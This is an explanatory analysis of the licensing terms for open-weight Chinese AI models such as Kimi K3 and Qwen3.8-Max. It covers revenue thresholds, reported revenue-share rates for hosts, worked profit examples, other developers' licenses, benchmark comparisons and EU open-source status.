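Two of the five results under Alibaba's license change under Moonshot's. The host with $30 million in total revenue can sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without paying a license fee, because it is below Alibaba's $50 million threshold. It can't do the same with Kimi K3. It is above Moonshot's $20 million threshold, so it needs an agreement, however much of its revenue comes from Kimi K3. To avoid negotiating, it could stop running its own copy and relay customers' requests to a certified partner. It would then earn a reseller's margin and could use its own chips for other models.

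The coding assistant maker with $80 million in annual revenue, which needs an agreement with Alibaba, needs none with Moonshot as long as neither it nor an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business. Its users have some control over the inputs, since they type their own requests and choose which files the model sees, but the exclusion for harnesses covers the product. The maker's size matters only for attribution, so it would need no agreement even with $8 billion in revenue. At $80 million, the assistant would have to show the name "Kimi K3" only if it had more than 100 million monthly users, because its revenue of about $6.7 million a month is well below the revenue threshold for attribution.

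The maker could lose this freedom without changing its product. If a cloud company that hosts models bought the maker, the two would become affiliates, and the assistant would require an agreement with Moonshot from the day the purchase closed.

Under Moonshot's license, the translation company with $80 million still needs no agreement, and it has more room to grow. Adding email drafting and a slide maker could make its tool an AI work assistant under Alibaba's license, but Moonshot's license has no such category. Offering a translation API to other companies is the greater risk. If that API counts as Model as a Service, the company needs an agreement for the translation tool as well.

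The cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement under both licenses, but the consultancy with $2 billion doesn't need one under either as long as it doesn't sell access to a model. If the consultancy gave a client's staff API access to a Kimi K3 server, it would need Moonshot's agreement for the server. It would then also need Moonshot's agreement for any client report its consultants drafted with Kimi K3, because people outside the firm would receive the model's output.

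### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since published the weights of a newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which companies can also run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Like Kimi K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate license called "kimi-k3.1-pro".

The new name does not show whether the conditions have changed. Moonshot would have had to edit the text even to keep every condition, because the attribution clause requires products to display "Kimi K3". It could also have changed the threshold, or added work assistants as Alibaba did. A host with $15 million in revenue can sell access to Kimi K3 without an agreement, but it has to check the new license before it switches its customers to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

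## How much do hosts pay, and who has signed?

The rates hosts pay for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are not public. Anonymous sources have told Reuters that Moonshot asks for up to 30 percent of a host's revenue from Kimi K3. They said Alibaba also wants a percentage, but in August it had not decided how much. Two companies, DigitalOcean and Chinasoft International, have confirmed agreements with Moonshot.

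### The reported percentages

The 30 percent figure first appeared on August 7, in the Reuters article about Alibaba's plans. In the version that Deccan Chronicle ran, two sources said Moonshot's partners had to share revenue, but only one gave a percentage. Both attributed the revenue share to the Kimi K3 license, but the license requires only an agreement, so Moonshot must ask for the share in negotiations.

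Nearly three weeks later, three people familiar with Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google gave Reuters the same maximum. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the Reuters report, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, describes it as a share of revenue from "K3-related services" on the three companies' clouds. Those services could include fine-tuning or reserved machines as well as tokens. A company's other revenue counts only toward the threshold. The second report makes the figure more credible because its sources knew about particular negotiations, although some of them may also have been sources for the first.

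Even if the figure is right, it is the most Moonshot asks for, and hosts may pay less. According to TMTPost, people in the industry had generally assumed a ceiling of 20 percent. A large cloud company that can bring Moonshot thousands of business customers has a good argument for a lower rate.

No report gives a figure for Alibaba. Reuters mentioned on August 26 that Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements, but gave no rate. No later report has given a newer figure for Moonshot.

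### The known agreements

| Company | Dealings with Moonshot | Evidence | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | Commercial agreement | Its chief executive confirmed it to Reuters | Undisclosed |
| Chinasoft International | Revenue-sharing agreement | Its stock exchange filing | Undisclosed |
| Some smaller cloud platforms | Similar agreements | Anonymous sources, who did not name them | Undisclosed |
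| Fireworks AI | Sells Kimi K3 | Its chief executive declined to discuss the arrangements | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Early talks in August | Anonymous sources; all three companies declined to comment | Moonshot sought up to 30% |

DigitalOcean, a US cloud company, is the clearest case of a host with an agreement. Its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed it but would not discuss specifics. His comments about what hosts pay for suggest that DigitalOcean pays Moonshot something, possibly a fixed fee instead of a percentage.

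Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, has confirmed a revenue share, but its agreement is weaker evidence about the license. Huxiu dates Chinasoft's filing to July 20, a week before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and license. According to TMTPost, Chinasoft and Moonshot split the income from tokens used on Kimi models. Chinasoft may therefore be reselling access to Moonshot's own service for a commission, rather than paying to host the weights itself.

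It is unclear whether Fireworks AI has a commercial arrangement with Moonshot. Reuters reported that Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks, "declined to discuss the company's commercial arrangements with Moonshot", which implies that some exist but does not confirm it. Fireworks supplies Kimi K3 to Microsoft's customers through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Fireworks runs the model and Microsoft handles purchasing, identity and billing. Microsoft's catalog entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the Fireworks service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems.

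Azure customers could therefore buy Kimi K3 by July 30, four weeks before Reuters reported Microsoft's talks with Moonshot. A deal might let Microsoft run the model itself. Microsoft had offered the earlier Kimi K2.6 on Foundry at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. Amazon added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock, its model platform, in February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Neither company needed a deal with Moonshot for those models because, as Interconnected points out, the requirement was new with K3. The new clause may explain why Microsoft began with Fireworks, but Microsoft could also have been cautious because US officials had publicly accused Moonshot of stealing technology.

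Many other companies sell access to Kimi K3. TMTPost counts more than ten outside channels, including Together AI, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra, and says several run the model on computing power they bought. Databricks offers it from machines in the United States. Any of these companies that runs the weights and has more than $20 million in revenue needs an agreement, so more agreements probably exist than have been confirmed. But a company that sells the model has not necessarily signed one, because it may be too small to need an agreement or may be selling without permission.

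None of the confirmed deals that Huxiu listed on August 27 was with Alibaba. The list came only 15 days after Alibaba published the weights, and companies can sign without announcing it. Comparing the hosts that offer Kimi K3 with those that offer Qwen3.8-Max would not show who has signed either. A host with $30 million in revenue can sell Qwen3.8-Max without an agreement, and a larger host might not offer it because customers prefer K3, whose downloadable version accepts images.

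### Measuring a cloud company's Kimi revenue

Besides the percentage, Moonshot and the three big cloud companies had yet to settle issues including revenue sharing, data access and the auditing of token usage, according to one of Reuters's sources.

A host that sells only tokens can calculate its Kimi K3 revenue fairly easily. But TMTPost explains that Amazon and Microsoft sell many services together under annual contracts, with discounts and reserved capacity, and that Kimi K3 may be a small part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. If a customer gets 25 percent off everything and uses Kimi K3 tokens with a list price of $1 million, the cloud company could count either $1 million or $750,000 as K3 revenue. A 30 percent share would then be $300,000 or $225,000. If the customer rents chips by the hour and runs several models on them, the cloud company and Kimi's developer also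 need a rule for how much of the rent counts as K3 revenue.

Moonshot would also want to verify how many tokens the cloud company sold, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. The cloud company could report a token count without revealing what anyone wrote, but Moonshot would have to trust that count unless the two hired an outside auditor.

### A worked example

Suppose a host sells 1 trillion input tokens and 200 billion output tokens of Qwen3.8-Max in a year at $2 and $6 per million, the overseas launch prices that Zhang reported for Alibaba's own service. Input brings in $2 million and output $1.2 million, for total sales of $3.2 million. If chips, electricity and other serving costs take 60 percent of that, or $1.92 million, the host has a gross profit of $1.28 million before any payment to Alibaba.

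| Revenue share | Payment to Alibaba | Gross profit left | Gross profit as part of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,280,000 | 40% |
| 10% | $320,000 | $960,000 | 30% |
| 20% | $640,000 | $640,000 | 20% |
| 30% | $960,000 | $320,000 | 10% |

A 30 percent share of revenue takes three quarters of this host's gross profit, leaving $320,000 to pay its engineers and sales staff. That remainder depends heavily on serving costs. If they were 50 percent of sales, the host would keep $640,000. At 70 percent it would keep nothing, and at 80 percent it would lose $320,000.

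A host owes a share of its revenue even when it makes no profit. This could be a problem for a young company, which may rent chips well before it has enough customers to use them. SiliconFlow's public cloud service cost more than twice its revenue to run in 2025.

The volume in the example is small for a large host. SiliconFlow handled about 579 billion tokens a day across all its models in April 2026, so it would process 1.2 trillion in about two days. But many of those tokens would have come from much cheaper models, and the company also gave away vouchers.

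An independent host with $3.2 million in total revenue would fall below Alibaba's threshold and keep the full $1.28 million. The same business inside a larger group could keep as little as $320,000 if Alibaba asked for what Moonshot reportedly wants.

### What hosts get in return

A host above the threshold gets permission to sell the model, which is the main thing it needs. Srinivasan also mentioned help optimizing the deployment and early access to the next version.

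Help with deploying models this large can save a host a lot of money. In the example, cutting serving costs from 60 to 50 percent of sales would save $320,000 a year, as much as a 10 percent revenue share would cost. But a good host may already know how to do much of this. Dan Fu, a vice president at Together AI, told Reuters that companies like Together make their money by optimizing the service. Moonshot's advice would be worth less to them than to a general cloud provider.

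Early access matters because Moonshot sells its new models before it publishes the weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot introduced that model in late October and planned to release the weights twelve days later, on November 4. A host that had to wait for the public download would miss the sales made before then and still need time to set the model up. A host with early access could at least have its machines ready when the weights come out, and its agreement might let it start selling sooner.

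Willison found seven providers selling Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out. They may have had the files or technical help in advance, but Moonshot could have given them either without a revenue-sharing agreement.

An agreement might also make the host a certified inference partner, although the license does not tie certification to payment. A customer with a very large consumer app might value the exemption from displaying "Kimi K3".

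### Who bears the cost?

The host may be able to pass some of the developer's share on to its customers. To keep its $1.28 million after paying a 30 percent share, the host in the example would have to raise its prices by about 43 percent, to $2.86 per million input tokens and $8.57 per million output tokens, without losing any sales. Alibaba's own service was cheaper at launch and can do more than the downloadable model, so a customer who is happy to use Alibaba has little reason to pay a host more.

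Interconnected notes that some customers will not send sensitive data to systems that a Chinese company controls. They may pay extra for a US host, especially if their alternative is a US model. Reuters put Kimi K3's listed prices at about a third of those for Anthropic's Fable, so K3 would still cost about half as much as Fable after a 43 percent increase.

The first prices for Kimi K3 showed no such increase. Most of the seven providers Willison found charged $3 and $15, the same as Moonshot. Hosts may have been absorbing the cost of a revenue share, or customers may have been paying for it by missing out on a discount. A host has no training costs to recover, so under a permissive license it can often charge less than the developer, and a revenue share could have prevented that. Scarce capacity in the first days would also explain why nobody undercut Moonshot, and it isn't known which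 of the seven had an agreement.

Hosts are less able to afford the charge when the developer cuts its own prices. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max at a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. If the host in the example cut its price for Qwen3.8-Max to match Qwen4-Max, its sales would fall to $2.4 million while its serving costs stayed at $1.92 million, leaving a gross profit of $480,000. A 30 percent share of sales would be $720,000, so the host would lose $240,000 a year. A 20 percent share would take the entire gross profit.

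The developer would then bear part of the cost too. It could accept a lower percentage, or insist on 30 percent and risk getting nothing if the host drops the model. A large host can also offer a permissively licensed model instead. Hosts below the threshold put further pressure on prices, since they pay no share and can undercut hosts that pay one.

### How many hosts do the thresholds reach?

Interconnected claims that almost all cloud platforms that resell models, from Amazon Web Services to "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips), exceed $20 million. This is certainly true of the largest cloud companies and plausible for most well-known US hosts.

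SiliconFlow is an exception, because its 2025 revenue of about $7.7 million was well under half of Moonshot's threshold and less than a sixth of Alibaba's. It is the largest independent host in China, so the others are probably below both thresholds too. Of the larger platforms that Huxiu names, only ByteDance's and Baidu's clouds would have to negotiate over Qwen3.8-Max, since Alibaba Cloud does not need permission to sell Alibaba's own model. Alibaba would have to negotiate with Moonshot over Kimi K3, although it is also one of Moonshot's investors.

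SiliconFlow may soon pass the thresholds. Its revenue rose more than sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. It would pass Moonshot's threshold at 2.6 times its revenue of $7.7 million, and Alibaba's at 6.5 times. A host growing that fast should plan for an agreement before it reaches a threshold.

The number of hosts above the thresholds is also a poor measure of their share of sales. A few large clouds may sell more of a model than dozens of small hosts, and Reuters describes the major clouds as the main route to business customers for developers like Moonshot. Moonshot could collect nothing from most hosts and still get a share of most sales if the big clouds sign.

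In late August, Huxiu concluded that the licenses had brought developers into negotiations, but that no published accounts yet showed significant income from them. Moonshot's accounts were still private. According to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had confidentially applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

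TMTPost reports that Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $300 million in mid-June, before Kimi K3 came out. At the full 30 percent rate, hosts would have to sell $100 million of Kimi K3 a year for their payments to add a tenth, or $30 million, to that revenue. At K3's launch prices and the example's mix of input and output, those sales would take about 17 times the example's token volume.

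## Why charge hosts, and what do other developers do?

Under a permissive license, a host can undercut the developer because it has no training costs to recover. The developer then has less money to train its next model.

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on training and expects to sell 100 million programming jobs before the model is out of date. Each job costs $1 to run, whoever runs it. The developer has to charge $1.50 per job to break even, while a host breaks even at $1. The table shows what happens if half the jobs move to hosts and the developer keeps its price.

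| | No hosts | Half the jobs at hosts, no charge | Half the jobs at hosts, 30% revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's break-even price | None | $1.00 | $1.43 |
| Earned toward training from the developer's own sales | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Payments from hosts | $0 | $0 | $21.4 million |
| Total toward training | $50 million | $25 million | $46.4 million |

In the middle column, the developer could recover the whole $50 million from its remaining customers only by charging them $2 per job, and more of them would leave. If the developer takes a 30 percent share of a host's sales, the host must charge at least $1.43 per job to cover its $1 inference cost. The share brings the developer money and also gives its customers less reason to switch.

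Hosts often make sales that the developer would not have made, although the example assumes otherwise. A US bank that refuses to send data to a Chinese company would not buy tokens from Alibaba. Alibaba therefore loses nothing when a US host serves the bank, and any payment from that host is extra income.

Selling tokens directly may also earn a developer less than a revenue share would. Goldman Sachs estimated in July that leading Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max earned a gross margin of 10 to 20 percent on inference, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛深度报告* (2026), a summary of the bank's report. At that margin, a developer keeps $10 to $20 of every $100 in sales. If a host made those sales and paid the 30 percent that Moonshot reportedly seeks, the developer would get $30 without using any chips. But a host with the same costs and prices would lose $10 to $20, so only hosts with lower costs or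 higher prices could afford that rate.

Hosting is also a growing business. Ramp, a US company that handles other companies' spending, tracks how many of its customers pay for AI. Among those that do, the share paying hosts rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

### Why publish the weights at all?

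A developer could avoid the problem by keeping its weights private, as Alibaba did with its earlier Max models. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (Interconnects is a different publication from Interconnected), most Chinese developers originally published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, where few people would have paid to try an unknown Chinese model.

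Published weights also make some customers more willing to use a model, because they can run it where the developer never sees their data and can't cut them off. But the weights don't show how the developer trained the model, as James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko (2026) for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. He advised organizations to be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine.

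A shortage of chips is another reason. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. US export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for.

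A developer with no spare chips loses few sales to hosts in the short run, because it couldn't have served those customers anyway. A revenue share lets it earn something from those sales. The chip shortage therefore explains both why Moonshot published the weights and why it wants large hosts to pay.

Alibaba's position is different because it runs a large cloud business. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products. Free weights can therefore bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, but a rival cloud can also host the same weights and rent machines to those customers. This gives Alibaba more to lose to a large host than Moonshot has.

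Chinese chipmakers benefit as well. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, chipmakers can tune their hardware and software directly for that model. This reduces the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips.

### Why charge only the large hosts?

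On July 28, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had described an idea it called "paid weights" to the South China Morning Post. Chinese developers would keep publishing their models but charge cloud platforms a commercial licensing fee to host them. Goldman saw this as a way to turn wide use into revenue, since developers earned almost nothing when other companies ran their models.

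Dina presented the idea as something Moonshot and Z.ai (another Chinese developer, also known as Zhipu) might do later, and wrote that anyone could host Kimi K3 for free. That was already out of date for large hosts, because Moonshot had published K3's license the day before. Goldman's idea is close to what Moonshot and Alibaba have done, except that a licensing fee suggests a price, and neither company has published one.

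A threshold lets a developer charge the hosts that can pay most without discouraging the rest. A startup with $2 million in revenue can help make a model popular, but 30 percent of its sales might not cover the cost of negotiating a contract. A large cloud company could owe enough to justify negotiating one, and it has business customers that the developer would struggle to reach.

Huxiu compares the new licenses to the one for Unreal Engine, software for making video games, which is free until a game earns more than a set amount. The comparison explains the purpose of a threshold well. But unlike Alibaba and Moonshot, Unreal's owner publishes its royalty rate and counts only the product's revenue, so a large studio can release a small game without owing anything.

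Counting the whole company's revenue makes the threshold easier to check. Listed companies publish their total revenue, so a developer can often tell whether a host is above the threshold without knowing its sales of one model. The drawback is that a large company can't try out the model commercially on a small scale and start paying only when sales pick up.

### From counting users to counting revenue

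Developers set limits for large companies before 2026, but they used to base them on the number of users. Meta's July 2023 license for Llama 2 required a company to ask for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. A company that grew past that number later did not have to ask.

Alibaba followed in August with a lower limit. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), which covered the first Qwen models, required permission for any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, no matter when it reached that number. It also barred people from using the models or their output to improve other developers' language models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), the license for Qwen2.5-72B, kept the user limit but replaced the ban with a requirement that anyone who released a model built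 or improved with Qwen credit Qwen in the documentation.

These limits suited social networks and phone makers, but they would rarely have affected a host. A host might process trillions of tokens for 5,000 business customers and still have far fewer than 100 million users. Automated agents have further weakened the link between users and sales. TMTPost estimates that one automated task uses tens to hundreds of times as many tokens as a simple question, and software can start such tasks without a person typing anything.

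In 2025 most Chinese developers moved toward permissive licenses. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traces the change to DeepSeek, which had released its V3 model under its own license but released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, under MIT. Many others then adopted MIT or Apache 2.0, and Alibaba released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Moonshot added only the attribution clause when it released Kimi K2. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, and Qwen had overtaken Llama as the site's most downloaded family, according to Jordamøn.

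Alibaba did not extend this to its Max models, and it later kept some others closed too. Around the start of April 2026, it released three models within three days, including Qwen3.6-Plus, without publishing their weights, Jordamøn reported. Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

Four months later Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max. Lv reported that the company wanted more influence over the software that people would build around AI agents. Politics may also have played a part. Alibaba showed the preview at the Shanghai conference where China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", though there is no evidence that the speech affected the company's decision. The new license let Alibaba seek influence over agent software while still charging large hosts.

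Software companies had already tried something similar. Huxiu points out that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all changed their licenses since 2018 because cloud companies were hosting their open-source products without paying them. Instead of simply paying, Amazon built its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB. It also developed the last freely licensed version of Elastic's search engine into OpenSearch. Several companies did the same with HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, and named their version OpenTofu. MongoDB still grew quickly, largely by selling its own hosted database, and in 2024 Elastic began to offer an open-source license again alongside its restrictive ones. A restrictive license can therefore protect a developer's own hosting business without bringing in much money from rival hosts.

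### What other developers chose in 2026

Chinese developers have chosen very different terms this year, sometimes for two models released in the same month.

| Model | License | Who needs permission | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 (April) | Custom | All commercial users | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | Custom | Commercial users above $20 million a year | The products that use the model |
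| Kimi K3 (July) | Custom | Model as a Service businesses above $20 million | The whole group |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Custom | Model as a Service and AI work assistant businesses above $50 million | The whole group |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Custom | Model as a Service businesses above $10 billion | The whole group |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August) | MIT | Nobody | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | MIT | Nobody | None |
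| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | None |

#### MiniMax

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that earns most of its revenue abroad, released its earlier M1 model under Apache 2.0, according to systems-analysis.ru. But its April 2026 license for M2.7 bars all commercial use without written permission, however small the business (MiniMax, 2026). People can still run the model for themselves, including to write code, and universities and non-profit organizations can use it for non-commercial research.

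Two months later MiniMax relaxed its terms. The M3 license requires written permission only if the products that use the model earn more than $20 million a year. Below that amount, a business must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax one email. Huxiu found that users were happier with these terms, and one thanked the company for listening to complaints about M2.7. Some developers still considered the definition of commercial use vague.

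MiniMax's $20 million threshold equals Moonshot's but works differently. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue and its first $10,000 of M3 sales needs only the label and the email, but it would need an agreement to sell Kimi K3. MiniMax's threshold also applies to every kind of commercial product. The translation company with $80 million in revenue needs no agreement for Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3, but it needs MiniMax's permission if its whole product runs on M3.

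MiniMax's wording is also unclear. A retailer that uses M3 in a free shopping assistant on a site with $5 billion in sales may be below the threshold if the "product" is the assistant, but is far above it if the product is the whole shop. The license also begins by granting rights for non-commercial purposes and deals with commercial use only in a later clause. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3*, a catalog page for a trial service, lists the model as ready for non-commercial use.

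MiniMax also sells some of its commercial licenses through Comfy, a company that makes software for generating images and video. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* describes a fixed monthly license and a custom license whose prices the parties set each year. With a fixed fee, neither side has to calculate how much revenue came from the model, but Comfy doesn't publish the amounts. The license for MiniMax Music 3, described on the same page, has a $20 million threshold based on the customer's aggregate revenue. A customer that uses two MiniMax models may therefore have to count its revenue in two ways.

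#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek raised its prices but did not change its license. Huxiu reports that in August it released the final version of V4-Pro, its largest model, and published the weights under the MIT license. At the same time, DeepSeek (2026) announced higher API prices from August 16, with a 50 percent discount outside peak hours.

DeepSeek raised its price for a million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times, according to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). These hours fall in the evening and at night in the United States, so an American company that uses the model during its working day pays $1.98, about 2.3 times the old price. A Chinese company working in peak hours pays 4.6 times the old price.

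DeepSeek told customers that it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, which suggests that it was short of computing power. Unlike a revenue share, the higher price earns DeepSeek nothing from customers who buy the model from a host, and it could lead more customers to do so.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that hosts could not match the company's costs. In leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by Huxiu, Liang said that DeepSeek set its prices to recover its investment in ten months and that outsiders couldn't do the same. That may have been true at the old prices. A host that needs $1.50 to produce a million output tokens, for example, would have lost money competing with DeepSeek at $0.87, but at $1.98 it can undercut DeepSeek and still make a profit. DeepSeek is relying on customers to pay extra for its speed and reliability.

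#### Z.ai

Z.ai has divided its models in the same way as Alibaba, although press reports often present it as the company that stayed with MIT. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model it released in August, has an MIT license, but its flagship, GLM-5.3, does not. Brand and Lambert quote a new clause that requires companies to pass a security review before any commercial use if they have a Model as a Service business and more than $10 billion in group revenue over 12 months.

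The definitions closely follow Moonshot's, down to the exclusion for end-user products, but the threshold is 500 times higher. Only some of the world's largest companies are above it, and noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the license behaves like MIT for everyone else. The license asks for a review instead of a commercial agreement and doesn't mention payment. Z.ai may really be worried about security, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason, which gives it some control over whether the largest clouds can sell the model.

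TMTPost attributes the different licenses to how each company earns money. Z.ai made 86.5 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own API and developer platform. According to TMTPost, Z.ai wants its models to be widely used because people who get used to them will eventually buy from it directly, while Moonshot depends on hosts and has to charge them.

The explanation is less convincing than it looks. The same article reports that Moonshot makes more than 70 percent of its revenue from API sales, so both companies mainly sell access to their models. Z.ai was also already releasing its flagships under MIT in 2025, when, according to Huxiu, it made 73.7 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. Its main source of income has changed very quickly since then, and the MIT license has evidently suited both kinds of business.

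Z.ai's results show that a developer can raise prices while giving its weights away. The company raised API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew to five times its earlier level. Z.ai had released a much better model, GLM-5, in February, so customers were probably paying for the improvement.

#### Alibaba's smaller models

Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, as DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) confirmed from the license file. According to eWeek, Alibaba says a compressed version can run on a laptop.

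Charging hosts for such a model would bring in little money, because many customers can run it themselves, and those who use a host pay much less per token than they would for a flagship. Most users of Qwen3.8-Max, however, need a host, so Alibaba has hosts to charge.

### Would hosts and customers switch to a free model?

A developer that charges hosts has to compete with developers that don't. Brand and Lambert warn about adding conditions when customers have so many good alternatives, open and closed. Huxiu similarly argues that a restrictive license becomes a drawback in itself when a model of similar quality is available under the MIT license.

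Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the flagship's weights, compares the main candidates on a range of tests. The table below gives four of the results and what each license would require of a host with $100 million in revenue.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 56.6 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 86.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
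| AutomationBench (automating work) | 39.8 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 1739 | 1682 | 1590 | 1769 |
| Agreement for a host with $100 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |

On the eight tests that have a score for every model, Qwen3.8-Max loses to GLM-5.3 on all eight and to V4-Pro on six. Z.ai ran many of these tests and had an interest in the outcome, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA. Brand and Lambert also consider Qwen3.8-Max weaker than other models of its size.

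The free models are also cheaper to host. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the V4-Pro weights take up 893 gigabytes. The smallest version of Qwen3.8-Max takes up about 1,450 gigabytes. A host that switched from Qwen to either model would avoid the negotiation and could probably use fewer chips.

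Alibaba is therefore in a weak position to demand a high percentage. Its model does best on GDPval-AA, where it is well ahead of V4-Pro and nearly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A company that builds office assistants might pay for that performance, and Alibaba's license covers such companies. But GLM-5.3 scores higher on that benchmark and is free for any company with less than $10 billion in revenue.

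Moonshot has a better case. Kimi K3 beats V4-Pro on six of the eight tests and GLM-5.3 on three. DigitalOcean made an agreement with Moonshot even though it could have sold MIT-licensed models without one, and many other hosts chose to offer K3.

These choices make sense because a host sells what its customers ask for. A customer that has spent months adjusting its instructions and tools to one model has to test everything again before it moves to another. If its host drops the model, the customer may find it easier to change hosts than models. A host can also offer both kinds of model and keep the one that needs an agreement for customers who insist on it.

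Free alternatives still limit what a developer can charge. In the earlier worked example, a host made $1.28 million of gross profit from $3.2 million of Qwen3.8-Max sales before paying Alibaba. If it replaced the model with a free one, made the same profit on each sale and kept 90 percent of the business, it would lose $128,000 of profit, so it should pay Alibaba no more than that, or 4 percent of sales. If it kept only half, it would lose $640,000 and could justify paying up to 20 percent. A developer will get 30 percent only from a host that would lose most of its customers by switching.

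Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models hold down what other developers can charge, even without a large share of the market. This can happen because a host needs only a believable threat to switch to a free model. New open-weight models keep appearing. Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0, according to Brand and Lambert, and in October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters.

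Download counts are poor evidence of whether users avoid restrictive licenses. According to noze, people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times by early September and GLM-5.3 only 94,403 times. But GLM-5.3's license restricts hardly anyone, and the Flash model is less than half the size, so size probably explains more of the gap than the license does. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) reports 2.78 million downloads for Kimi K3, despite its restrictions, and just 38,800 for Qwen3.8-Max. K3 had been available for about two weeks longer, which can't account for such a large difference. The two licenses are similar, so people must have had other reasons to prefer K3.

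MiniMax went from barring commercial use to setting a $20 million threshold in two months. This suggests that it found the first license too costly, though it never gave that as the reason.

Developers that charge can also hope that their rivals will follow. Z.ai used MIT for GLM-5.2 and added its clause in the next version. If other developers do the same, a host that switches models to avoid an agreement may face one a few months later. The host would keep its rights to the older weights, though, and somebody could train them further, much as Amazon continued to develop Elastic's software. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and additional training alone raised its DeepSWE score from 46.2 to 66.9. Such training takes chips and skilled researchers, which large cloud companies have and most small hosts do not.

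Microsoft, Amazon and Google are above even Z.ai's threshold, so they must pass the company's review to host GLM-5.3. But they can sell DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking for permission, which gives them an alternative when they negotiate with Alibaba or Moonshot.

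## Is the model still open source, and what follows in EU law?

Qwen3.8-Max is an open-weight model, but it does not meet the usual definition of open source, because some companies need Alibaba's permission to use it. That requirement probably also disqualifies it from the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Even with a permissive license, it might not have qualified, because the exemption does not cover the most powerful models and Qwen3.8-Max is probably one of them.

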